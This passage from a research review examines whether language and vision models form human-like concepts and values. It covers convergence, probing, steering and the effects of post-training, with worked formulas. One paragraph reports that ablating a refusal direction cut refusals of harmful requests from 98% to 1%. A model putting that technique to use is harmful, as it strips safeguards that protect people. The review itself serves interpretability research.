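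It is also unclear whether better language models still agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, agreement levelled off as scores on knowledge and reasoning tests rose. Agreement also levelled off among base models alone, so post-training doesn't explain it. Herbst and colleagues found that agreement correlated with scores on a general-knowledge exam at 0.66 when they used detailed, clean captions and at 0.46 when they used the Wikipedia captions. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Herbst and colleagues measured one correlation across older and newer models, while Koepke and colleagues tested whether the trend among older models predicted the newer ones.

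Another measure connects all the items in each model by the shortest possible network and counts the links that two models share. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that about 88% of the links shared by image and text models joined an item to its nearest neighbour. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but it has not been established that they increase with model size.

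### When only the objective changes

Vision and language models usually differ in both their data and their objectives, so these scores can't separate their effects. Even if systems that learn by prediction form the same concepts from pictures as from words, and their architecture makes little difference, a system that learns from reward could still form quite different concepts.

Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations. But 60 of the 78 were trained contrastively, mostly on different sets of images, so this too is mainly evidence about differences in training data. Another of their results suggests that the objective does matter. The representations of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, became less similar to those of language models after further training to classify images.

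Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models to see whether pairs that were relatively similar on one set of images were also relatively similar on others. This depended strongly on the training objective, while architecture and size seemed to matter little. Similarities between self-supervised models carried over more reliably than those involving models trained on human labels. The models also tended to cluster by objective. However, different objectives often came with different training data, so some of this effect may be due to the data.

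*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) compared a contrastive network with a network of the same architecture trained on labels. On simple images, the networks had similar middle layers, but their last few layers diverged rapidly and closely fitted each network's own objective. The contrastive network's middle layers also came to suit the labelling task, but the label-trained network's middle layers didn't come to suit the contrastive task. This somewhat supports the hope that self-supervised training produces the more general representation.

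Supervised and self-supervised networks can also behave similarly. Geirhos (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, found that they made similar errors on images, and that neither kind made errors much like people's. So even if different objectives lead to the same concepts, those concepts may not be human ones.

None of these comparisons includes a network trained by reward, which is needed to compare an agent with a language model. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for models that predict the effects of actions. Pendharkar's experiment comes closest, because it varied the objective while keeping the observations the same. Adding reward to latent prediction changed what information the network kept, so the representations clearly failed to converge, though only in a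 very small and artificial world.

### The case for alien concepts

Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons why a very capable AI might think in concepts unlike ours. There may be many ways to divide up the world, with human needs and brains determining which one we use. Other concepts may be more useful than ours, especially for demanding tasks. And if the world is very different from our picture of it, a system that models it more accurately will move further from that picture.

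Del Rivo thinks alien concepts are unlikely for perceptible things such as dogs and chairs, provided that the system has already learned to pick out what people pick out, because the features people use may be the best way to tell what counts as a dog. He thinks alien theoretical concepts are very likely, since people have replaced most of their fundamental physics since ancient Greece but not their concept of a dog. A superhuman system might keep replacing theories and explain events in terms that nobody else has used.

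An AI that learns new concepts might still keep older ones for ordinary use because they can be easier to calculate with. For example, a cannonball's path is much easier to calculate with classical mechanics than with quantum mechanics. Del Rivo expects this advantage to matter less as systems become more advanced, and he notes that a better concept can also make a hard problem easy.

An observer may also have no use for some of our concepts. Del Rivo gives the example of the pawn in chess. Nobody would group pieces of wood, ivory and plastic together as pawns without the game, because its rules make the grouping useful. He expects AI systems to invent many specialised concepts like this for their own purposes. If they do, people may find those concepts hard to interpret, and a method that works on a system's everyday concepts could fail on them.

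Language models may be partly protected from this. Del Rivo partly accepts the view that any system that really learns a human language must acquire the concepts its words express. In that case, the models' human concepts would come in large part from human text, and the same objective applied to other data might not produce them at all.

### From trees to promises

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from photographs and captions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that an image can hardly convey a thought such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that two models can't reach the same representation if their data contain fundamentally different information. Agreement about dogs and cars is therefore weak evidence that models will agree about rights, loyalty or blame.

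Wentworth's argument seems to extend to some social facts. Ana's promise to visit her brother can still affect what they both do a month later, even though her exact words will probably have stopped mattering by the evening. Any system that has to predict the family's behavior over several weeks would therefore do better if it represented her commitment. But commitment is only part of the concept of a promise. The trading agent that grouped promises with threats also represented commitment. It didn't need to distinguish promises from threats because it never had to predict who would feel entitled to complain.

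Moral concepts depend even more on what an observer needs to predict. A shove, a joke and a week of silence can all be cruel, although they have almost nothing physically in common. We group them by what they do to the victim and how other people judge them. This category is useful to a system that has to predict shame, blame or forgiveness, but a system that only predicts where people will walk could do without it. In this respect, cruelty is more like a chess pawn than a tree, though people are less free to decide what counts as cruel than to set the rules of chess.

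Language models have to predict how people assign blame. If several of them group cruel acts together, the simplest explanation is that they learned from many of the same human judgements. Their agreement may be enough for a developer who plans to start from a language model, but it is weak evidence that a system trained in another way would form the same concept.

Comparisons between models should also cover fine distinctions. Two models could score well on a small sample because both represent promises as similar to oaths and contracts, yet differ on whether a promise from which the listener has released the speaker is more like a kept promise or a broken one. To test this, researchers could collect thousands of accounts of promises and train three otherwise identical networks on them, one to predict the text, one to reproduce people's verdicts and one to earn a reward for closing sales.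 They could then compare how the networks represent released promises. If the sales network grouped them with broken promises while the other two kept them apart, this part of the concept would depend on the objective, even if all three networks represented trees the same way.

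## How far language models represent people and their values

Researchers who look for concepts of people in language models have to decide what counts as a model having such a concept. Four tests are useful, and the concept of a promise illustrates them.

If a language model represents the human concept of a promise, a probe should be able to detect from the model's internal states whether someone has made one, with controls to check that the probe isn't just detecting words such as "vow". Changing the part of the state that the probe reads should change what the model writes next. The concept should extend to new cases, such as a promise made by nodding. The model should also relate the concept to others as people do, so that a promise is closer to an oath than to a forecast.

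A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a model that grouped promises with commercial transactions might still predict text about promises well. But if a developer taught it a rule about promises from a few examples, the model might also apply the rule to sales but not to oaths.

Only base models show what predictive pretraining alone produces, because a post-trained model's concepts may come partly from its later training. Many studies mix the two kinds of model.

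### Similarity and categories

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used only base models. They showed each model several descriptions, each followed by the word it described, and then a new description without its word. They treated the internal state from which the model predicted the missing word as its representation of the concept. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of single words like "bat", because a full description usually has only one meaning.

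Llama 3 70B named the right object from its description 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. The researchers also gave one description a false label, such as a random string, and asked about the same description again. With no other examples, the model repeated the false label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead, so it was not simply looking up the description in its prompt.

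They then compared the model's representations with people's judgements. The baseline was FastText, an older method that stores one fixed list of numbers per word.

| Comparison with people | Llama 3 70B | FastText | Ceiling from human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two concepts (rank correlation) | 0.776 | 0.464 | not reported |
| Odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% | 67.7% |
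| Sorting objects into categories | 90.6% | 77.9% | not reported |

Random guessing would pick the odd one out 33.3% of the time, so the model got a little over halfway from chance to the ceiling. People made these choices from pictures, and the model did worst where they relied on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues compare this with people blind from birth, who learn about colour mainly by inference. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the model learned only from text.

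The representations also captured differences of degree. Across 52 pairings of a category with a feature, such as animals with speed, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. This is good evidence that prediction alone can organise concepts of objects much as people do. But Xu and colleagues did not test whether the model relies on these representations when it generates ordinary text, and they warn that it may not.

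In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) found a less human pattern. They tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They generally did not separate base models from post-trained ones. When they grouped the items by the similarity of a model's internal states, the groups matched the human categories moderately well, with an average score of about 0.55 at each model's best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

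In the one model tracked through pretraining, OLMo-7B, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, so prediction alone produced much of this structure.

The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is, so Shani and colleagues checked whether a model's representation of "robin" was closer than that of "penguin" to its representation of "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2. BERT, an older model that learns by filling in missing words, reached 0.38.

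The low typicality correlations may not conflict with the graded judgements that Xu and colleagues recovered, because the methods differed. The main typicality results came from the models' input layers, which store words before context affects them, while Xu and colleagues gave their model a full description and several examples. The low correlations show that the distance between two isolated words is a poor guide to typicality in these models, but the models might still represent typicality in another form.

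### Do models compress concepts more than people do?

Shani and colleagues also argue that models and people differ in how much detail their categories keep. They score a set of categories C for items X by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot D$$

where I(X;C) is how many bits an item's category reveals about which item it is, D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category, and β sets the balance between them. With eight items in two groups of four, the first term is 1 bit. Putting each item in its own group raises it to 3 bits but reduces D to zero. A low total means that the categories are few and compact.

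The groups computed from the models had lower totals than the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more efficiently, while people keep "inefficient" distinctions that help with flexible reasoning.

The comparison probably favours the models, though. The researchers formed the groups with k-means, which searches for groups with a small D, and they define D by distances between a model's own representations. Human categories would tend to do worse on this measure even if the model also represented them well. The totals also showed no reliable relation to the models' scores on a general-knowledge exam. The typicality results are better evidence that the models differ from people, because the algorithm doesn't favour either side there.

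### Base and post-trained models on the same judgements

Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (*Cat, Rat, Meow*, 2025) compared 17 base models with 15 post-trained ones, using 2,539 questions about which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. For each model, they measured how often its internal states favoured the answer most people chose, and reported the score from the best layer. Chance agreement is 50%, and an individual person agrees with the majority 82% of the time.

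| Model | Base | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenELM 450M | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Minitron 4B | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Some base models, including a very small one, matched people about as well as an average person does. The scores will have been somewhat inflated because the best layer was chosen using the same questions that were used for scoring. Other models matched people well only after post-training, and *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) also reports significantly better agreement in instruction-tuned models. The base models that scored lower may still have had the information, since changing the distances between concepts can alter these scores without adding information.

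The base models' errors were sometimes systematic. When asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat", most people chose "meow", but every base model's internal states placed "rat" closer. Both answers make sense, since the question doesn't specify a kind of similarity. But a developer who relied on the model to generalise from "cat" would get a different result from the one most people expect.

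A model may also fail to use information that its internal states contain. After instruction tuning, the smallest Llama model scored 0.80 when tested on its internal states but only 0.48 on its written answers. Tests of written answers can therefore underestimate what a model represents, particularly in small models.

Larger models may do better at harder comparisons. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, of the models it compared, GPT-4 came closest to people's judgements of sentences. But GPT-4 is post-trained, so this result can't show how much of the agreement came from predictive pretraining.

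### Training on concepts as well as words

If predicting exact words makes a model's concepts less human, rewarding it for predicting any word with the right meaning might help. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026), the researchers tested this on nine base models with between one and eight billion weights. For each suitable noun, verb or adjective in a text, they made a set T* of words that could replace it. The added loss is

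$$-\log \sum_{t \in T^*} p(t \mid \text{preceding text})$$

Suppose the text is "She kept her promise", and a model gives probabilities of 0.10 to "promise", 0.15 to "word" and 0.05 to "vow". The ordinary loss is 2.30. If all three words are in the set, the new loss is 1.20, because it uses their combined probability of 0.30.

The researchers trained the models further on about two million tokens, either with ordinary token prediction alone or with the new loss on the selected words. They compared the models' sentence representations with people's similarity ratings on nine datasets. The table gives average rank correlations, multiplied by 100, for one of the two methods of finding synonyms.

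| Model | Base | More token prediction | With concept loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.3 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.9 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 42.5 | 44.2 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 41.6 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 48.6 | 49.0 | 50.4 |

Across all nine models and both methods, the gain over token prediction alone ranged from 0.45 to 4.30 points on this corpus and averaged about 1.6. Using random sets of words as substitutes made the results worse, so the meaning of the substitutes mattered. Putting extra weight on the same words in the ordinary loss didn't produce the same gain in similarity.

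The gain is real but small, and it doesn't show that token prediction fails to learn concepts. The candidate substitutes came from each model's 100 most likely predictions, and one method chose among them using the model's representations. The models must therefore already have learned a good deal from ordinary training about which words are interchangeable.

The effect also nearly disappeared after a different kind of training. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani used 50,000 sets of labelled sentences to train the models to represent a sentence as closer to one that follows from it than to one that contradicts it. Scores rose to between about 75 and 82, and versions of the same model scored almost the same. The large improvement suggests that the earlier scores depended heavily on how the models arranged their information, though the models may also have learned new information from the labelled sentences.

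Treating near-synonyms as equivalent could also be risky when the concept is a value. "Thrifty" and "stingy" may fit the same sentence, but only "thrifty" expresses approval. Ordinary token prediction rewards the model for working out which word the writer would choose, and a concept loss that put both words in one set would weaken that reward. The researchers warn that their method might stretch the boundaries of concepts too far.

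### Moral judgements without labels

Most evidence about concepts concerns objects and common words. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) examines whether base models can distinguish right from wrong in moral judgements without being given the correct answers.

One study tested the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B on questions from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements by crowdworkers, and ETHICS, a set of short scenarios. In one scenario, someone feeds a neighbour's dog expired meat, and the model has to label the claim that this was clearly wrong as true or false.

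The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. For items xᵢ with provisional labels yᵢ, one part of its score is

$$\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other items and their labels})$$

where the probabilities come from the base model. The other part penalises contradictions. ICM starts with a few random labels, tries changes, and mostly keeps those that raise the score. Suppose the current labels say that it is wrong to lie to a friend and fine to help a stranger. The model will probably then find it more likely that cheating a neighbour is wrong, so a labelling that follows this pattern scores better than a random one.

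On Norm Bank, ICM reached at least 81% accuracy with all four models. When asked directly, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B did little better than chance, while the 70B version scored about 75%. Post-trained versions asked directly did better than the base versions but worse than ICM. The approximate results on ETHICS for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

| Kind of question | Asked directly | With ICM |
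|---|---|---|
| Everyday right and wrong | 65% | 86% |
| Duty and fairness | 58% | 80% |
| Which of two experiences is more pleasant | 52% | 60% |

This suggests that base and post-trained models differ more in how readily they give moral judgements than in whether they can make them. A base model won't necessarily treat a question as a request for its best answer. ICM removes that obstacle by giving the model many related cases at once.

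ICM's success also suggests that a moral distinction is among the patterns a base model most easily finds when given claims about what is wrong or reasonable. Labels can be coherent without being moral, for example if they mark which stories mention animals. Alizadeh and colleagues note that ICM works only when the concept is already salient to the model.

Some of the accuracy may come from pretraining text that contained test items along with their verdicts. Both collections had been public for years, and the longer everyday cases in ETHICS came from a Reddit forum where readers judge other people's conduct. Scenarios written after the models' training data ended would better test whether the concept extends to new cases.

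The ETHICS items were also easier than many real moral questions, because the dataset excluded ambiguous ones and often required four of five annotators to agree. A score of 86% on such items is weak evidence of how well a model judges cases where a kind act breaks a promise. ICM measures only answers, so it can't show which internal states produced them.

### Probing and steering ten values

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) looks inside six models, each with three to nine billion weights, for ten concepts it calls values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. Four of the models are explicitly instruction-tuned and none is labelled a base model, so the results can't establish what predictive pretraining alone produces.

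For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. The related sentences had to include the value's name. The researchers then had a model briefly explain each sentence and asked GPT-4o to score every word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. A linear probe learned to predict these scores from the internal states of the model under test.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues next applied the probes to stories about concrete events and to written reasoning about decisions. For example, a curiosity probe should recognise a story in which children find an old diary and spend hours working out what it says, even though the word "curiosity" never appears. In every model, probes generally responded more strongly to texts about their own value than to texts about the other nine. The probes were trained on abstract explanations, so this is good evidence that they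 learned more than the value's name.

The researchers then used the probe directions to steer the models. Pushing a model's state along a value's direction made the model more likely to call an event relevant to that value and to choose the option associated with the value in a decision. Pushing the other way had the opposite effect. This answers the objection that a probe may find information the model never uses, at least for these post-trained models and tasks.

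Steering had no clear effect on judgements about the abstract explanations. Zhang, Kang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may act as stable anchors, but they also offer a simpler explanation. They had removed events and decisions on which the model already gave a very firm answer, whereas nearly all the abstract texts were clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant. Adding 1 to the log-odds of an answer raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.99 only to 0.996. Steering could therefore shift the log-odds equally for both kinds of text but visibly change the probabilities only for the events and decisions.

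### What the generated sentences can show

Using GPT-4o to write and score the training texts made it possible to collect thousands of examples with a score for every word, but the probes therefore learned GPT-4o's idea of each value. If GPT-4o associates individualism with selfishness more than most people do, a probe could reproduce that error perfectly.

This worry is smaller because some of the stories and decisions came from public datasets, including Wikipedia, Quora and CNN, and because three other AI models largely agreed with the probes about which event stories were relevant. But the models may have learned similar associations from similar text, so their agreement doesn't show that people would agree too. Ratings from people in several countries would be better evidence.

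The unrelated sentences also made part of the task easy. One describes wildflowers and children playing in a park, which a probe could distinguish from a discussion of patriotism by detecting any talk of nations or society. Comparing all ten values guards against that shortcut, but some of them, such as satiety and patriotism, are very different in meaning. A harder test would require a probe to distinguish equality from fairness, or courage from recklessness.

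Another ambiguity is that the scores measure how relevant a word is to a value, not whether anyone upholds it. A story about a traitor may be as relevant to patriotism as one about a loyal soldier. A probe that scores both highly has detected the topic of patriotism, but a system meant to follow people's values must also distinguish loyalty from betrayal.

Steering doesn't fully settle this either. If steering a model towards curiosity makes it choose a treasure hunt over going home, the steering might have increased its preference for curious behaviour, or it might just have made the curiosity-related option more prominent. A better test would offer two options equally relevant to integrity, such as returning a lost wallet and keeping the money. If steering towards integrity reliably made the model favour returning the wallet, that would be evidence that the direction distinguishes honesty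 from dishonesty. It wouldn't show whether the model cares about honesty without the steering.

The similarity studies show that base models organise their concepts of objects fairly similarly to people, and ICM shows that base models can make many moral judgements. But the evidence that representations have a causal role in what a model does comes from steering post-trained models. These studies therefore don't establish that role in base models. Repeating *BACH-V* on the base version of each model, with texts written by people, would show how much of the causal role comes from predictive pretraining.

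### What one person believes or feels

Representing the concept of curiosity is easier than representing that a particular child is curious. Suppose a passage describes a girl who can't put down a diary in the attic while her brother is bored. A probe that averages its scores over the whole passage may detect curiosity without showing which child is curious, which someone would need to know to help both children.

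A similar problem arises with beliefs. In the earlier story, Ana takes a taxi to the hospital because she doesn't know that her brother has gone home. To test whether a model represents her belief, a researcher could write pairs of stories that use nearly the same words. Her brother would be at home in both stories, but Ana would hear the news in only one. A probe trained on these pairs should then work on different stories, such as one about a man looking for keys that his wife has moved.

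The researcher could next replace the state that seems to encode Ana's belief with the state from the other story. If this changed the model's prediction of where she will go but not its answer about where her brother is, the model would be using separate representations of the belief and the fact. A small transformer showed this kind of separation in the experiment with two automata. A person's false belief is harder to infer, because it depends on what she could have seen or heard.

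The ETHICS results give a little evidence about feelings. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores on its utilitarian questions to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people. But their example can be answered without adding up benefits across a population. The model only has to pick the more pleasant of two afternoons with a younger brother, one when he giggled whenever he was caught and one when the game tired him out enough for a quiet nap.

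The results may therefore show that these models are weak at comparing degrees of feeling, even when they can tell pleasant events from unpleasant ones. Llama 3.1 70B scored 76% when asked directly and 82% with ICM, so size seems to help. People may also find such comparisons hard and agree on them less. A useful test would change one detail of the afternoon at a time, such as whether the brother wanted to stop playing, and check whether the model's prediction of how he felt changes as people's predictions do.

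### Whose values?

High agreement with a moral dataset shows that a model can predict the judgements of the people who labelled it. For ETHICS, those people were English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Norm Bank also records what its participants thought, which is why Alizadeh and colleagues call it descriptive. A high score on either dataset doesn't show that a model would predict moral judgements in Jakarta or Lagos equally well.

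Rebecca Johnson and colleagues found an early example of cultural skew in the version of GPT-3 available in 2021. They gave it texts that expressed values from several countries, and its output sometimes shifted those values towards dominant American opinion. That model is long out of date, so we can't infer from this finding how large the effect is now. The skew may be another case of the tendency to give probable answers that McCoy and colleagues found with shift ciphers.

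More recently, Alizadeh and colleagues measured how models treat different groups, though not how well they predict each group's values. They combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 descriptions of people by nationality, religion, wealth and other characteristics. Base models gave the wrong answer in 12.0% of cases on average, post-trained models in 9.9%, and base models with ICM in 4.1%. ICM helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

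Some of these errors may be accurate reports about the world. The benchmark counts it as an error if a model denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country. The denial might reflect a judgment that they don't deserve the right, or knowledge that their government doesn't respect it. Adding "should" to the statements reduced the error rate considerably in all the models, as one would expect if some of the original answers were descriptions of injustice rather than approval of it.

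The improvement from ICM is also hard to interpret. The correct label for a given right is the same for all 213 groups, and ICM rewards labels that predict each other. ICM will therefore tend to overrule an answer that differs for one group, whether the difference came from prejudice or from knowledge of how that group is treated. Lower error on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean the model understands people's situations better.

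Searching for one coherent set of labels is a bigger problem when people disagree. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 30% in another think that adult children must take in an elderly parent. ICM has to give that claim a single label, so it would discard the disagreement.

The word-similarity results suggest that models may be poor at representing even ordinary disagreement. Linhardt and colleagues tested whether a model's internal states favoured one answer less strongly when people were more divided. The correlation was below 0.4, and larger models did no better. A model can therefore learn the majority answer without learning how many people reject it. The questions were about words, though, so moral disagreement may work differently.

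A good cross-cultural test would have a base model predict how several populations answer the same questions, and score how well it predicts the differences between them. It should use surveys in each population's own language as well as English, because a translation may lose part of what a question means to respondents. It should also include groups within a country, because a model might predict the average answer in India well and still poorly predict how a Dalit woman in a village thinks her neighbours ought to treat her.

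## What later goal training does to pretrained representations

Suppose the company's sales agent, which began as a base model that distinguished promises from forecasts, now tells customers "it will arrive on Friday" as if nobody would hold it to that. We can't tell from this behaviour whether the new training erased the model's concept of a promise, reshaped it, or left it intact and changed only how the model uses it.

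To help separate these cases, a researcher can train one probe on the base model's internal states and apply it unchanged to the sales agent, then train a second probe on the sales agent's own states.

| What happened to the concept | Probe from the base model | New probe | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, but used differently | Works | Works | A prompt or a few examples can restore the old behaviour |
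| Reshaped | Fails, or makes new errors | Works, perhaps with different boundaries | New systematic errors, such as treating released promises as broken |
| Erased | Fails | Fails | The model relearns the concept about as slowly as one that never had it |

Neither probe can show conclusively whether training erased the concept. Training might only change the coordinates in which the model stores the concept, in which case the old probe would fail even though no information was lost. Since a probe's failure is weak evidence that information is missing, better evidence of erasure is that the model relearns the concept slowly.

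### Truth and refusal

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. Some of these versions had received only supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on examples of good responses, and others were the finished "instruct" models.

They first looked at facts, using pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied internal states from the true sentence into the false one, one position and layer at a time, and recorded which copies pushed the model towards answering "true". For the Llama models, the maps of where facts are stored were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. Copying a base model's states into a post-trained model almost always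 worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. So the post-trained models could still use the old representations of facts, and had also developed new ones that the base models couldn't use.

The distinction between true and false statements also survived. On six sets of statements, a probe trained on the base Llama model did between 2.3 percentage points worse and 3.8 points better at classifying the instruct model's states than a probe trained on the instruct model itself. Steering the instruct model with the base model's truth direction was about as effective as steering it with its own.

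For refusal, however, the base model's direction had a much weaker effect on the instruct model than the instruct model's own direction. The instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its internal states cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

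This doesn't show that post-training changed the model's concept of harm, because the model could keep its old concept and connect it to a new assistant behaviour, refusal. A better test would be to train a probe on the base model to recognise harm to people, then apply it to the instruct model. The result on truth isn't a strong test of persistence either, because developers usually reward correct answers, so post-training itself favours keeping a representation of what is true.

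### What supervised and reinforcement training change

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, started from the same base model each time and trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning, on identical mathematical data. They then compared the models with a crosscoder, which learns a common list of features from two models' internal states. For each feature, it also learns one vector for rebuilding the base model's states and another for rebuilding the trained model's. The relative size of these vectors indicates which model the feature belongs to:

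$$\frac{\|w_{\text{trained}}\|_1}{\|w_{\text{base}}\|_1 + \|w_{\text{trained}}\|_1}$$

A value of 0.5 means the models share the feature equally. A value near 1 means the feature is new in the trained model, and a value near 0 means the trained model has dropped it.

Most features were near 0.5 after either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. But supervised fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8 and a noticeable number near 0, while reinforcement learning produced few of either. The models' scores on questions outside mathematics differed in a similar way.

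| Model and test | Base | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, common sense | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |

The base version of Qwen3-4B scored no better than guessing on the five-option common-sense questions. The model probably already had much of the relevant knowledge, since mathematical training is unlikely to have added it. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed whether the model used that knowledge.

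To test this, Shi and colleagues took questions that the base model got wrong but the model got right after reinforcement learning. They found a small set of features (50 in one model, 16 in the other) that were more active on these questions after the training. Amplifying these features in the base models made them answer between 12.5% and 55.6% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and test. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the base model already had the knowledge. The higher figures support that, but the lower ones are weaker evidence, because the base model had failed every question, so its score could only rise, and random guessing on four-option questions would get a quarter of them right.

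Crosscoders can also overcount or undercount the features that training adds. According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), a feature that seems to exist only in the trained model may also be present in the base model, where the crosscoder rebuilds it from other features. Some of the "new" features after supervised fine-tuning may therefore be old ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders favour shared features and can miss small changes from narrow training that have a large effect on behaviour. The contrast between the two kinds of training is more reliable than either count, since the same method produced both counts.

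### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning. They trained a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, chemistry or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, producing dozens of versions with each method. Among versions that had learned the new task equally well, scores on older abilities hardly changed after reinforcement learning but fell substantially after supervised fine-tuning.

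Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's predictions less. It generates answers from the model itself and makes the successful ones more likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards answers that someone else supplied. In a small version of the experiment, a network saw a picture of a digit and could give any digit of the same parity. Suppose it sees a 4 and starts with probabilities of 0.6 for "4", 0.3 for "2" and 0.1 for "7". Reinforcement learning would ideally remove "7" and keep the ratio between the other two, giving 2/3 and 1/3. The divergence of these new predictions from the old ones is

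$$-\ln 0.9 = 0.105 \text{ nats}$$

Training on labels that always say "2" would be just as correct, but the divergence would be −ln 0.3, or 1.204 nats.

In this small experiment, the divergence between the old and new predictions on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting when measured as KL(old‖new), and 93% when measured in the direction used in the example above. In the language models the figure was 71%. How far the network's internal states moved was a much poorer predictor, at 52% to 55%. This makes sense if many internal changes are harmless, and it means that a researcher can't infer from a large shift that the model has lost its concepts.

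Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose correct labels as close as possible to the small network's existing predictions, it forgot less than under reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which a Gemma model forgot more than a Qwen model when both learned from a larger Qwen model's answers. On one unfamiliar science test, the supervised Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. In the simulations with simple bell curves in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), supervised training can cause less forgetting when the starting predictions have a single peak, but reinforcement learning is more robust when they have several. A language model's predictions probably have several.

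*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), a study of internal mechanisms, conflicts with the divergence explanation. It looked for the attention heads that a model relied on to answer chemistry questions. Attention heads are the components that let a transformer use earlier tokens. After two passes through the training data, the supervised model retained 59.0% of the original model's heads for this task. The model trained by reinforcement learning retained 72.5%, even though its predictions had diverged further from the original's.

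I would give this result little weight against the larger study, though it is a reason not to treat divergence as a complete explanation.

The heads were those involved in the new task, not in the older abilities at risk. By another count in the paper, the supervised model shared 52% of the original heads and the reinforcement learning model shared 68%. But each set contained about half of all the heads in the model, so random sets of the same sizes would have shared 46% and 51%. The supervised figure is close to chance, and noise in the search for heads may explain part of it. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already been fine-tuned with supervision, and tested only one small model.

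### How training on one value changes others

These studies mostly concern facts and skills. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values from the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They trained four base models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on one value at a time, using two methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples of the value. The second used 4,000 pairs of responses in which one response followed the value more closely, and only 49 of the values had enough data for it.

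They then tested each trained model on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model's score for a value v₂ was a before training on v₁ and a′ afterwards, the effect of the training was

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

For example, if training a model on honesty raised its score for fairness from 0.6 to 0.7, the effect would be 0.25, because the training closed a quarter of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.6 to 0.45 would give −0.25.

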